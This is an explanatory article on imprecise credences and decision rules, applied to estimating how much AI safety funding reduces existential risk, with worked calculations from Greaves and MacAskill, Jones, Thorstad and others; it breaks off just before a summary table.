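# Imprecise credences as an alternative to point estimates of AI risk reduction

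## How is the value of reducing AI risk put into a single number?

An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Some philosophers hold that beliefs should take this form when the evidence is too thin to pick out one number, and the effect of money on the risk from advanced artificial intelligence may be such a case. Funders and researchers who ask how much good AI safety work does commonly start with a point estimate, a single number for an uncertain quantity. Here, that quantity is how much a given amount of money would reduce the chance of catastrophe. They multiply the estimated reduction by the value at stake and compare the result with the good the same money would do elsewhere. Critics reply that nobody can supply a single number for the reduction.

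The risk in question is of an existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, describe two ways AI could cause one. A system far more capable than humans might take control to pursue its own aims, or an authoritarian government might use such a system to make its rule permanent. AI safety research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

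Answers like these are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Credences can guide decisions through expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty recommends the option with the highest expected value.

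Applied to spending on AI risk, this gives a short formula:

lives saved per dollar = (p₀ − p₁) × V ÷ C

Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the spending, p₁ the probability with it, V the value lost in a catastrophe (counted in lives) and C the cost. The risk reduction, p₀ − p₁, is a net figure, so it already accounts for any chance that the spending makes catastrophe more likely.

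V can be calculated without counting future people. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks. However, the most striking results count future people.

### The Greaves and MacAskill calculation

In a 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill assumed that 10¹⁵ people are still to come, in expectation, and that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, or one chance in 100,000. Multiplying the number of people by the reduction in probability gives 10¹⁰ lives for $1 billion, or 1,000 lives per $100. They added that "one could debate these numbers".

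In the 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill keep the 0.001% figure but derive it from two estimates. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1% or more, which they consider highly conservative because expert estimates are usually between 1% and 10%. They also estimate that spending $1 billion would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying 0.1% by 1% gives 0.001%. The paper was later published as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025).

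The assumed size of the future changed more. The 2021 paper uses three values for it. The main estimate of 10²⁴ lives allows for space settlement and conscious digital beings, while the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ assumes only ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years. For comparison, the paper uses insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. This benchmark leaves out any long-run effects of the bednets.

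| Expected future lives | AI safety: lives per $100 | Multiple of the bednet figure | Risk reduction per $1 billion at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 10¹⁸ (low) | 1 million | 40 million | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted) | 100 | 4,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last column, which follows from the formula by division, explains much of the argument's appeal. Even on the restricted estimate, the assumed risk reduction could be 4,000 times too large and spending on AI risk would still do as much good as spending on bednets.

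The estimated value of reducing AI risk depends partly on what "a reduction in risk" means. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, distinguishes absolute reductions (from 10% to 9%, say) from relative ones (1% of the original 10%, which leaves 9.9%). *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an old estimate that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%, but finds it unclear which kind of percentage was meant. The post treats the reduction as relative and assumes a 10% risk and thirty years of spending, which gives a cost of $375 per present life saved, compared with $4,500 for bednets. If the reduction were absolute, the cost would be $37.50.

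Thorstad's larger point concerns V. A civilisation that survives one catastrophe can still be destroyed by a later one. Many people who worry about existential risk estimate the total risk this century at 15% to 20%. If the risk stays at 20% in every later century, with ten billion lives in each, preventing a catastrophe this century gains an average of five centuries' worth of people, or 50 billion lives. Reducing the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000 then gains 500,000 lives on average. In the Greaves and MacAskill calculation, this comes to 0.05 lives per $100, which is twice the bednet figure instead of 4,000 times. The large multiple returns if risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. Thorstad's models also treat every catastrophe as an extinction, which leaves out futures in which a large population lives on under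 a hostile AI or a permanent dictatorship. Still, the calculation shows how much V can change while the estimated risk reduction stays the same.

### The same input in an economic model

Jones finds a large value for reducing AI risk without counting future generations. US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much society should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

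In the model, a single representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time extinction risk, which arrives after ten years in the baseline case. The risk is 1% without any spending, and unlimited spending could remove half of it. The parameter ξ is the share of this removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones sets ξ at 0.5 in the baseline and varies it from 0 to 0.99 in simulations. These values are assumptions and are not based on any measured effect of safety spending.

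At the baseline the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If ξ is 0.2 the figure drops to 7.2%. If ξ is 0.8 it is 12.5%, lower than the baseline because more effective spending finishes more of the job for less money. The relationship is steep at the bottom end. Jones shows that the optimum is zero when, approximately,

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where T is the number of years of spending and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, as a multiple of annual GDP. The baseline values are 0.5, 10 and 0.6, whose product is 3. Cut ξ to a fifth and the product is 0.6, so the model recommends spending nothing.

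Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain parameters from uniform distributions. The average optimal share was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. It was zero in 33.1%, mostly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give the exact right number, but that it is far above current spending.

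Other economists have dealt with the same gap differently. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what society should pay to avoid AI doom by comparing a risky future with one in which the payment has removed the risk entirely. This measures what eliminating the risk would be worth, but leaves open whether spending could eliminate it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (October 2026) sets the productivity of safety research in its model by assuming that a 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the same proportional cut in the underlying hazard lowers it to about 10%. The paper takes the starting probabilities from forecasters but assumes the effect of the pause.

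### The complaint of arbitrariness

Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The complaint starts from this lack of evidence. The claim that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes isn't based on any measured frequency, because nobody has watched many civilisations develop advanced AI, some with an extra $1 billion of safety research and some without, and compared the number of catastrophes. Someone who said 0.1% or 0.01% would contradict no observation and could explain equally well how research helps. The formula multiplies its inputs, so a figure ten times smaller gives ten times fewer lives per dollar. The size of the result therefore depends on which of several equally defensible inputs the author chose, even though it looks like a finding about AI safety.

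Estimates of the value of reducing AI risk rest on weaker evidence than those for asteroids. By 2012 a NASA survey costing $71 million had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and astronomers can estimate how often the large ones strike. Greaves and MacAskill still have to assume a 1% chance that a ten-kilometre impact would end humanity. But Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's paper, points out that the technology for removing asteroid risk is much better defined than anything available for AI, where the probability of disaster is itself subjective. On the main estimate of future lives, detecting the remaining large asteroids would save 300,000 lives per $100, while spending the same amount on AI safety would save a trillion.

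This objection is to the probabilities themselves, not to uncertainty about whether the risk will be reduced. An insurer does not know whether a particular house will burn down this year, but records of similar houses fix the probability within narrow limits, so the insurer can calculate an expected value. Greaves and MacAskill are right that ignorance of the far future is no objection by itself, because their argument already uses probabilities. The objection also differs from the worry about fanaticism. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to the 2021 paper, illustrates that worry with spending $1 billion on a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe when the money could almost certainly help many people. The worry would remain even if the 1-in-100,000 chance had been measured.

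Averaging over several estimates instead of guessing one number still requires choosing how to average. In the main calculation, $1 billion reduces the risk by 10⁻⁵, while a pessimistic case that Greaves and MacAskill also consider implies a reduction of 10⁻¹⁰. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the first figure gives 100 lives per $100 and the second gives 0.001. Their ordinary average is about 50, but their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 0.3. Greaves and MacAskill use a geometric mean for pandemic risk, arguing that the highest estimate in effect determines an ordinary average. That reason is sensible, but it is a judgment about method that no data settle. Jones's average of 8.1% depends in the same way on his uniform distributions.

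Greaves and MacAskill express some sympathy with the complaint. They answer that a credence can be unreasonable even when no conclusive argument rules it out, and that the credences needed to defeat their conclusion are unreasonable in this way. An estimate as low as 0.001 lives per $100 requires combining the restricted estimate of the future with a 0.001% chance of AI catastrophe and the assumption that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that chance. They acknowledge that the issue is contentious, and they answer the proposal to use sets of probabilities in much the same way.

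This is a strong answer to a critic who disputes only the size of the risk reduction, especially with 10²⁴ lives at stake, where almost any reduction is large enough. It is weaker against a critic who doubts that the work lowers the risk at all. Chevalier mentions one way well-meant policy could backfire. If the United States slows its own AI development at some cost, other countries may respond strategically in ways that increase the risk. With 10²⁴ future lives, spending $1 billion in a way that raised the probability of catastrophe by 0.001% would destroy a trillion expected lives per $100, as many as the original calculation saves. Greaves and MacAskill think it overly pessimistic to insist that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to do harm, but the critic only needs to hold that the evidence leaves open whether the work lowers or raises the risk.

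## What does it mean to believe a set of probabilities?

Someone who thinks the evidence leaves open whether safety work lowers or raises the risk can represent that belief with a set of probability functions. A probability function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every proposition the person has a view on, and the numbers have to be consistent (the probabilities of rain and of no rain add up to 1). The standard theory represents all of a person's beliefs with a single function. The alternative uses a set of functions, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen named the person's representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the philosopher James Joyce's comparison of this set to a committee. Each function represents a member with an exact opinion on everything, and the person believes whatever all the members agree on. If every member puts rain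 above 50%, the person thinks rain is more likely than not, but if some put it above 50% and others below, the person has no view on which is more likely.

Take an invented safety project, S. It lowers the risk from AI with probability p, which is worth +100, and otherwise it backfires, which is worth −100. Its expected value is

100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

A funder who puts p at 0.55 calculates an expected value of +10 for S. If the funder's representor instead contains functions with every value of p from 0.45 to 0.65, the expected value ranges from −10 to +30. Doing nothing is worth 0, so S is better than doing nothing under the functions where p is above 0.5 and worse under those where p is below 0.5.

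### Ranges and the set behind them

The lower probability of a proposition is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. For "S lowers the risk" they are 0.45 and 0.65. For "S backfires" they are 0.35 and 0.55, because each function's two probabilities must add up to 1. Likewise, S has a lower expected value of −10 and an upper expected value of +30.

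These quantities can also be read as prices. Imagine a ticket that pays 100 if S lowers the risk. The funder would pay at most 45 for it and sell it for no less than 65. At 55, the funder would neither buy nor sell. Bruno de Finetti, who founded the betting approach to probability, assumed that anyone unwilling to buy at a given price must be willing to sell at it, which implies that each person has a single fair price for the ticket. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains, C.A.B. Smith questioned that assumption in 1961, and the statistician Peter Walley built a full theory without it in a 1991 book. If a person's buying prices meet some modest consistency conditions, some set of probability functions yields them.

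There is usually more than one such set, though. A representor with only two values of p, 0.45 and 0.65, gives the same prices as one that also includes every value in between. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who began defending sets of probabilities in the 1970s, requires the in-between values because he thinks someone torn between two views should not rule out any compromise. But a compromise can include a belief that neither side holds. Suppose two advisers each think that a research breakthrough and an international treaty are independent events. One gives each event a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both events happening are therefore 1/9 and 4/9. Averaging the two advisers' probabilities gives 1/2 for each event and 5/18 for both. Independence would require 1/4 for both, so under the average the events are no longer independent.

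Ranges also leave out comparisons between propositions. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and each function in the set gives it a chance b of landing heads, where b can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. The probability of heads on the first toss is b, and the probability of heads on both of the first two tosses is b². These have the same range, but b is larger than b² under every function, so the person is definitely more confident of heads on the first toss than of heads on both. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, notes that this can happen whenever the ranges do not include their endpoints.

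The same goes for projects. Let S-plus be S with a guaranteed extra benefit of 1. S-plus is better than S under every function, even though its expected value ranges from −9 to +31, which overlaps almost entirely with the range for S. Or let T be a project that succeeds exactly when S backfires, with the same stakes, so that its range is −30 to +10. Doing both S and T is worth exactly 0 under every function, because whenever one project succeeds, the other backfires, but adding their ranges would give −40 to +40. The belief is therefore the whole set of functions, and the ranges only summarize it.

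### Learning from evidence

When evidence arrives, the person updates each function separately by the usual rule. The new probability of a proposition is the old probability of the proposition and the evidence together, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Any function that gave the evidence a probability of zero is removed from the set.

Say a pilot study of S turns out well, and under every function this result is r times as likely if S lowers the risk as if it backfires. Each value of p then becomes

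rp ÷ (rp + 1 − p)

If r is 2, the range moves from 0.45–0.65 to about 0.62–0.79. The expected value then runs from +24 to +58, and S beats doing nothing under every function. If r is only 1.1, the range becomes 0.47–0.67 and the expected value runs from −5 to +34, which still includes negative values. r must exceed 1.22 to bring the lowest value of p above one half. A bad result would have to be more than 1.86 times as likely if S backfires to bring the highest value below one half. The funder has no settled view of S, but less evidence would turn them in favour of it than against it.

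This kind of updating fails if the set is too wide. Rinard describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth of them are. Suppose a person has no idea which, and so starts with every probability from 0 to 1 that all are green. After the person draws one green marble and puts it back, a probability that started at h moves to h ÷ (0.1 + 0.9h). The set still runs from 0 to 1 with no gaps, and drawing more green marbles would never narrow it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Walley accepted the result, saying that complete ignorance is a trivial state and that nearly ignorant starting points do allow learning. For example, someone who starts with 0.1 to 0.9 moves to about 0.53–0.99 after one green marble and to 0.92–0.999 after two.

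Rinard also argues that ignorance never justifies the full range. Suppose a person knows that one urn holds a million marbles, all green except one, and knows nothing about the colours in another. They should be more confident of drawing green from the first, so no function in their representor can give green from the mystery urn a probability of 0.999999 or more. This is a good argument against the view, which Joyce and Walley have both held, that a person with no evidence should use the full range. It doesn't refute the use of sets of probabilities, but it means that somebody has to decide which functions to leave out.

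Evidence can also widen a range, which is called dilation. The best-known case, from the philosopher Roger White, can be applied to S. Someone who knows whether S will lower the risk takes a fair coin, paints over its markings, and writes the true answer on the heads side and the false answer on the tails side. The funder sees the coin land with "S lowers the risk" facing up. Before the toss, the probability of heads was 0.5 under every function. Now the coin has landed heads only if the visible answer is true, so the probability of heads is 0.45 to 0.65. If "S backfires" had landed face up, it would have been 0.35 to 0.55. The funder knows before the toss that their credence in heads will widen whichever answer they see.

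White took this as a sign that the theory is defective, since a person's present credence should match what they expect to believe later. Each function in the set does meet this requirement. A function that gives heads 0.65 after one answer gives it 0.35 after the other, and the average is 0.5. Each update is also sensible given the probability that function assigns to S. But it is still uncomfortable that free information can leave the funder less able to judge a simple bet on heads.

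### How an imprecise credence differs from uncertainty about a number

The range from 0.45 to 0.65 differs from a confidence interval in both source and meaning. A 95% confidence interval is calculated from data, using a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and nobody has collected a large sample of projects like S. A pollster whose interval for a candidate's support is 45% to 65% can also still have one exact credence that the candidate will win.

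Nor is the range a set of guesses about the funder's real credence. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls that the "black box" reading. On this reading the person has a single credence that nobody, perhaps including the person, can measure exactly. On Levi's own reading there is no single credence to find, and the person may use any function in the set to work out expected values. (Levi kept the word "imprecise" for the black box and called the other case "indeterminate". Walley's usage, in which "imprecise" covers both, has become the common one.)

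A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, which Levi discusses, shows that the two readings differ in practice. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they have one hidden credence, these preferences contradict each other, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. If their credence in black is a set running from 0 to 2/3, they can choose this way without contradiction, because black is less likely than red under some of the functions and more likely under others.

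An unknown objective chance does not by itself call for a set of probabilities. Rinard repeats an example from Joyce in which a fair coin toss selects one of two urns, one full of blue balls and the other full of red. After the toss, the chance of drawing blue is either 0 or 1, but nobody knows which. The right credence in blue is still exactly 0.5, because the toss was fair. The funder's range for S therefore does not mean "the true chance is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.65".

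Finally, the funder does not have a probability distribution over the values of p. Someone who does can take the weighted average of those values, which gives a single probability. If all the values from 0.45 to 0.65 get equal weight, the average is 0.55 and S is worth +10. If 0.45 gets three quarters of the weight and 0.65 gets the rest, the average is 0.5 and S is worth nothing. Slightly more weight on 0.45 would make S harmful in expectation. A person who chooses by such an average has a precise credence. An imprecise credence has no weights, and much of the argument over best guesses is about whether people ought to supply them.

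### Reasons for holding imprecise credences

One reason is that evidence can be thin. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses should put heads at 0.5. Someone who has never seen the coin tossed might also say 0.5, but only because nothing favours either side. Joyce argues that these are different states of belief and that a single number hides the difference. Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference appears in how the two people respond to new evidence. One more head hardly moves the first person, while the second might go from 0.5 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that this reply captures a difference, but points out that it gives no reason to prefer betting on the familiar coin, as many people do. However, the width of a range is not a reliable measure of how much evidence someone has. Two equally reliable witnesses who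 disagree about a coin's bias add evidence without narrowing the range, and dilation widens it with no loss of evidence.

Evidence about AI safety is often thin and conflicting. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, gives the example of campaigning for a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety research time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But it might come while AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to carry over. It might also let computing power and better algorithms accumulate, allowing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends, or hold back only the developers who care about safety. Someone could study all of this carefully and still be unable to say whether a pause makes catastrophe more or less likely, without thinking the two equally likely. DiGiovanni uses the case as an illustration and does not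 claim that beliefs about a pause must be this unsettled.

Levi's main reason is that a person may see their own mind perfectly clearly and still judge that, on the available evidence, any single number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". He thinks this would be true even of a superhuman reasoner, so better arithmetic or introspection wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. The usual advice for someone with no evidence is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how they describe the possibilities. In an example of van Fraassen's that DiGiovanni retells, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and that is all anyone knows. The probability that a cube's side is less than half a metre is 1/2 if we treat all lengths as equally likely, 1/4 if we do the same for face areas, and 1/8 if we do it for volumes. A representor can include all three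 answers.

People's reactions to small improvements provide a further reason. If a funder thinks S is exactly as good as doing nothing, any bonus should make S better. But with the range from −10 to +30, a bonus of 5 gives −5 to +35, and S is still worse than nothing under some functions. Only a bonus above 10 would make S better under all of them. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening, and it distinguishes incomparable options from equally good ones. DiGiovanni applies it to the open letter calling for a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures. Someone who trusts the signatories a little, but has no idea whether a pause would help, should update every function in the set if the number rises to 40,000. It would still be strange for them to conclude that a pause must now be a good idea.

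Staying undecided when a small bonus is added to one option seems right, but it doesn't prove that the person lacks a precise credence. Someone with a hidden credence of 0.47 or 0.56, who can't tell which, would also be unmoved by the bonus. Ruling this out requires accepting Levi's claim that a person could still hesitate with perfect self-knowledge. So mild sweetening supports imprecise credences mainly for people who are already convinced that precise ones are arbitrary.

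### The edges of the set

If 0.55 is an arbitrary choice for a single estimate, so are 0.45 and 0.65 as the ends of a range. DiGiovanni concedes this and says the underlying belief is vague, so no exact boundary describes it perfectly. In his view, a set with somewhat arbitrary edges is still less arbitrary than a single number, because it doesn't force a choice among all the values in between.

If a sharply bounded set seems falsely precise, Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, suggests treating the representor as a fuzzy set, to which functions can belong to a greater or lesser degree. A function with p = 0.55 might belong fully, one with 0.45 to degree 0.5 and one with 0.42 to degree 0.1. Rinard had already objected that this only moves the sharp boundary. There would still have to be a lowest value of p whose degree of membership is above zero, and the evidence doesn't determine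 what that value is.

Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed something similar in 1982, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. They rank probability functions by how reliable they are and ignore those below a threshold, which the person has to choose and which can vary with the circumstances. In their tennis example, if the players are known to be evenly matched, only functions that put the first server's chances of winning near one half are reliable. If one player is far better but nobody knows which, the most reliable functions are those that put the chances near 0 or near 1. A range from 0 to 1 would miss that pattern.

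Rinard's own solution is to use a range only to rule out the values outside it as definitely wrong, without claiming that every value inside it is a live option. Several ranges can then be correct at once, some more informative than others, and there is no need to find the exact edge. The drawback is that no formal description of a belief can be both fully accurate and as specific as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes a more practical approach. A model of belief needs only as much detail as the problem demands, just as someone calculating the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus.

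A small change in the lower edge for S matters most when the edge is near 0.5, where S breaks even. Moving it from 0.45 to 0.44 changes the lowest expected value from −10 to −12, but S is still better than nothing under some functions and worse under others. Moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 makes S better than nothing under every function. The funder's verdict on S then depends on a boundary that, by the funder's own account, the evidence does not fix.

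## How can one choose when the probabilities are a set?

Suppose the funder can pay for only one project, and a second candidate, K, appears. K has a sure benefit of 5, S is still worth 200p − 100, and doing nothing is worth 0. S beats K if p is above 0.525, but some functions in the funder's representor put p above that figure and others put it below. The funder then can't simply maximize expected value, because an option has an expected value only relative to a particular probability function. K is ahead by 15 under the function with p = 0.45, S is ahead by 25 under the function with p = 0.65, and the funder has no weights for averaging the two.

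By the early 1950s, economists and statisticians had worked out rules for choosing without any probabilities. The funder could apply one of these to the two possible outcomes of S, +100 and −100. The philosopher Seamus Bradley, in a doctoral thesis on scientific uncertainty and decisions, objects that such rules waste information. Here, they would ignore the funder's knowledge that p is between 0.45 and 0.65. Rules for imprecise credences therefore calculate expected values separately under each probability function in the set, then compare them.

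*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) starts from the minimal requirement that nobody should choose B when an available option A has a higher expected value under every function in the set. When the set contains only one function, this is ordinary expected value maximization. The requirement rules out doing nothing, because K is better by 5 under every function, but it leaves the choice between S and K open.

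In the formulas for the rules, E(A, f) is the expected value of option A under function f, and low(A) and high(A) are the lower and upper expected values of A.

### Rules that exclude options

Maximality turns the minimal requirement into a complete definition of preference:

A is preferred to B if and only if E(A, f) > E(B, f) for every f in the set

The maximality rule permits an option if no other option is preferred to it. On the funder's menu, it permits S and K, which are incomparable, and excludes doing nothing. The name comes from Walley's 1991 book, although Levi and others had studied the same rule earlier under different names. A post titled *a note against the maximality rule* applies it to a pause in AI development that lowers existential risk with a probability of 0.45 to 0.65, the same range as for S.

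E-admissibility, where E stands for expectation, asks for a function that puts the option first:

A is permitted if and only if, for some f in the set, E(A, f) ≥ E(B, f) for every option B

Levi formulated this rule in the 1970s, and Mogensen calls it the liberal rule. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, also cites a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good as a source for it. On the funder's menu, the rule gives the same result as maximality. S ranks first when p is above 0.525, K ranks first when p is below 0.525, and doing nothing never ranks first.

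Interval dominance compares only the ranges:

A excludes B if low(A) > high(B)

K is worth at least 5 and doing nothing is worth at most 0, so K excludes doing nothing. K does not exclude S, which could be worth 30. The philosopher Henry Kyburg once proposed a much stricter version, in which an option qualifies only if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the highest expected value of every alternative. None of the options here qualifies. Bradley rejects the strict version because it so often leaves nothing to choose, and Kyburg gave it up after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld.

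### Rules that usually pick one option

The funder still has to spend the money on S or K. Γ-maximin decides by the worst case, using the statisticians' letter Γ for the set of probability functions:

choose the option with the greatest low(A)

The lowest expected values are −10 for S, 5 for K and 0 for doing nothing, so a person following the rule chooses K. The rule is based on each option's worst expected value, not its worst outcome, which for S is −100. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its best-known formal foundation in 1989. Gärdenfors and Sahlin recommend it once the person has discarded the probability functions that are too unreliable to use.

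The Hurwicz rule mixes the worst case with the best. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for other work, proposed it in a discussion paper of February 1951. As *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains, he meant it for cases in which the evidence supports no probabilities at all, so his version averages an option's best and worst outcomes. Bradley gives the version for sets of probabilities, which averages expected values:

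choose the option with the greatest w × low(A) + (1 − w) × high(A)

The weight w is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how pessimistic the funder is. S scores −10w + 30(1 − w), or 30 − 40w, and K scores 5 whatever the weight. The Hurwicz rule therefore picks S if w is below 0.625 and K if w is above it. At w = 1 the rule becomes Γ-maximin. The funder cannot learn what w should be from evidence about S, so the rule replaces choosing a probability with choosing a degree of pessimism.

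The rule also ignores everything between the two extremes. Hurwicz, later working with Kenneth Arrow, showed that this follows from some plausible-looking conditions. One is that it shouldn't matter which possibility brings which payoff, as long as the payoffs are the same. Another is that merging two possibilities should change nothing if each option has the same payoff in both. Together with two more basic conditions on preference, these imply that any two options with the same best and worst outcomes are equally good. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* treats this result as too restrictive, and as a case of plausible conditions combining to cause trouble. A funder with imprecise credences faces a further difficulty, because the score depends entirely on the edges of the representor, which the evidence leaves vague.

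Minimax regret uses a different idea of the worst case. An option's regret under a function is the amount by which it falls short of the best option under that function. The rule finds each option's largest regret and picks the option for which this is smallest:

choose the option with the smallest R(A), where R(A) is the maximum over f of [the highest E(B, f) of any option B − E(A, f)]

S has its largest regret, 15, at p = 0.45, where it is worth −10 and K is worth 5. K has its largest regret at p = 0.65, where it is worth 25 less than S, and doing nothing is worth 30 less than S there. Minimax regret picks S because its largest regret is the smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in 1951 for choices without probabilities. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, credit two 2011 papers, by Takashi Hayashi and Jörg Stoye, with extending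 it to sets of probabilities.

With only two options, S and K, minimax regret amounts to comparing them at the midpoint of the range. At p = 0.55, S is worth 10 and K is worth 5, so a funder who follows the rule chooses S, just as someone with a point estimate of 0.55 would. *Posterior Regret G-Minimax Estimation of Insurance Premium in Collective Risk Model* (Boratynska, 2008) considers a similar case in insurance, where an actuary can't settle on one starting distribution for the number of claims and so gets a range of premiums. If the loss from an error grows with its square, the premium with the smallest maximum regret is exactly halfway between the lowest and the highest. The choice is therefore sensitive to the ends of the range. If the lower end for S were 0.39 instead of 0.45, its largest regret would be 27, and the funder would switch to K.

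Halpern and Leung instead measure regret against what the person could have got by knowing the outcome in advance. The funder's regret is 95 for choosing K when S would have succeeded, and 105 for choosing S when it backfires. The largest expected regret is then 57.75 for S and 61.75 for K. S is still the choice, but the two versions can disagree. If K were worth 9 instead of 5, the first version would pick S and the Halpern and Leung version would pick K.

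Both versions also depend on which other options are available. Suppose the funder could also choose a project D worth 200 − 400p, which is +20 at p = 0.45 and −60 at p = 0.65. On the first way of measuring regret, the largest regret of S rises to 30 while that of K stays at 25, so the funder must switch from S to K. Yet the funder would never choose D, whose largest regret is 90. Bradley compares this to a diner who orders chicken, hears that there is no more fish, and switches to steak.

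If the deadline for funding D has already passed, the funder must also decide whether to keep D in the comparison. The funder chooses K if D stays in and S if it is dropped. Halpern and Leung prove that someone who keeps lost options in the comparison and learns nothing new along the way will never reverse an earlier plan. They acknowledge that many theorists think it irrational to care about options that are gone.

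### Where the rules disagree

Interval dominance excludes fewer options than maximality does. Suppose the funder can run S efficiently or run it in a way that wastes 1 unit. The wasteful version is worse under every function, so maximality excludes it. But its range of −11 to +29 overlaps with the efficient version's, so interval dominance does not exclude it.

The coin of unknown bias described earlier is a problem for more of the rules. In Bradley's version, one bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all do. The first bet is better under every probability function in the set, but both bets have the same range of expected values. Interval dominance, Γ-maximin and the Hurwicz rule use only the ends of that range, so they can't separate the bets. Minimax regret favours the first bet because it has no regret under any function.

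Maximality and E-admissibility can differ only when there are at least three options. Let O be the opposite project to S (called T earlier), which is worth 100 − 200p. Suppose the funder can no longer do nothing and must support S, support O, or choose H, which returns the money to the donor for a fee of 1 and so is worth −1 for certain.

No function in the representor puts H first. If p is above 0.5, S is worth more than 0, and if p is below 0.5, O is. At exactly 0.5 both are worth 0, which is still better than −1. E-admissibility therefore excludes H. But S is better than H only where p is above 0.495, and O is better than H only where p is below 0.505. Neither project beats H under every function, so maximality permits H. Γ-maximin goes further and requires it, because the worst cases for S and O are −10 and −30. (If the funder could toss a fair coin between S and O, that lottery would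 be worth 0 under every function and maximality would exclude H too.)

Schervish and colleagues use an example with the same structure. Two bets on opposite outcomes each pay 1 if they win, a third option pays a sure 0.4, and the probability of either outcome could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Whatever the probability, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so the sure 0.4 is never best. Maximality still permits it, and Γ-maximin selects it.

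A single menu from Troffaes separates four of the rules. It consists of six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%:

| Gamble | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Range of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

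Gamble 4 is worth at most 2.30, less than the sure 2.35 from gamble 5, so even interval dominance excludes it. Gamble 6 passes that test, but maximality excludes it because it is worse than gamble 1 unless heads is more than 75% likely, which the evidence rules out. Gamble 5 passes maximality because no single gamble beats it at every probability in the set. But gamble 2 beats it whenever heads is less than about 41% likely, and gamble 3 beats it whenever heads is more than 35% likely, so one of them always beats it. E-admissibility therefore excludes gamble 5, although Γ-maximin picks it.

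The verdicts on all three menus are as follows. The Hurwicz row gives equal weight to the worst and best cases.

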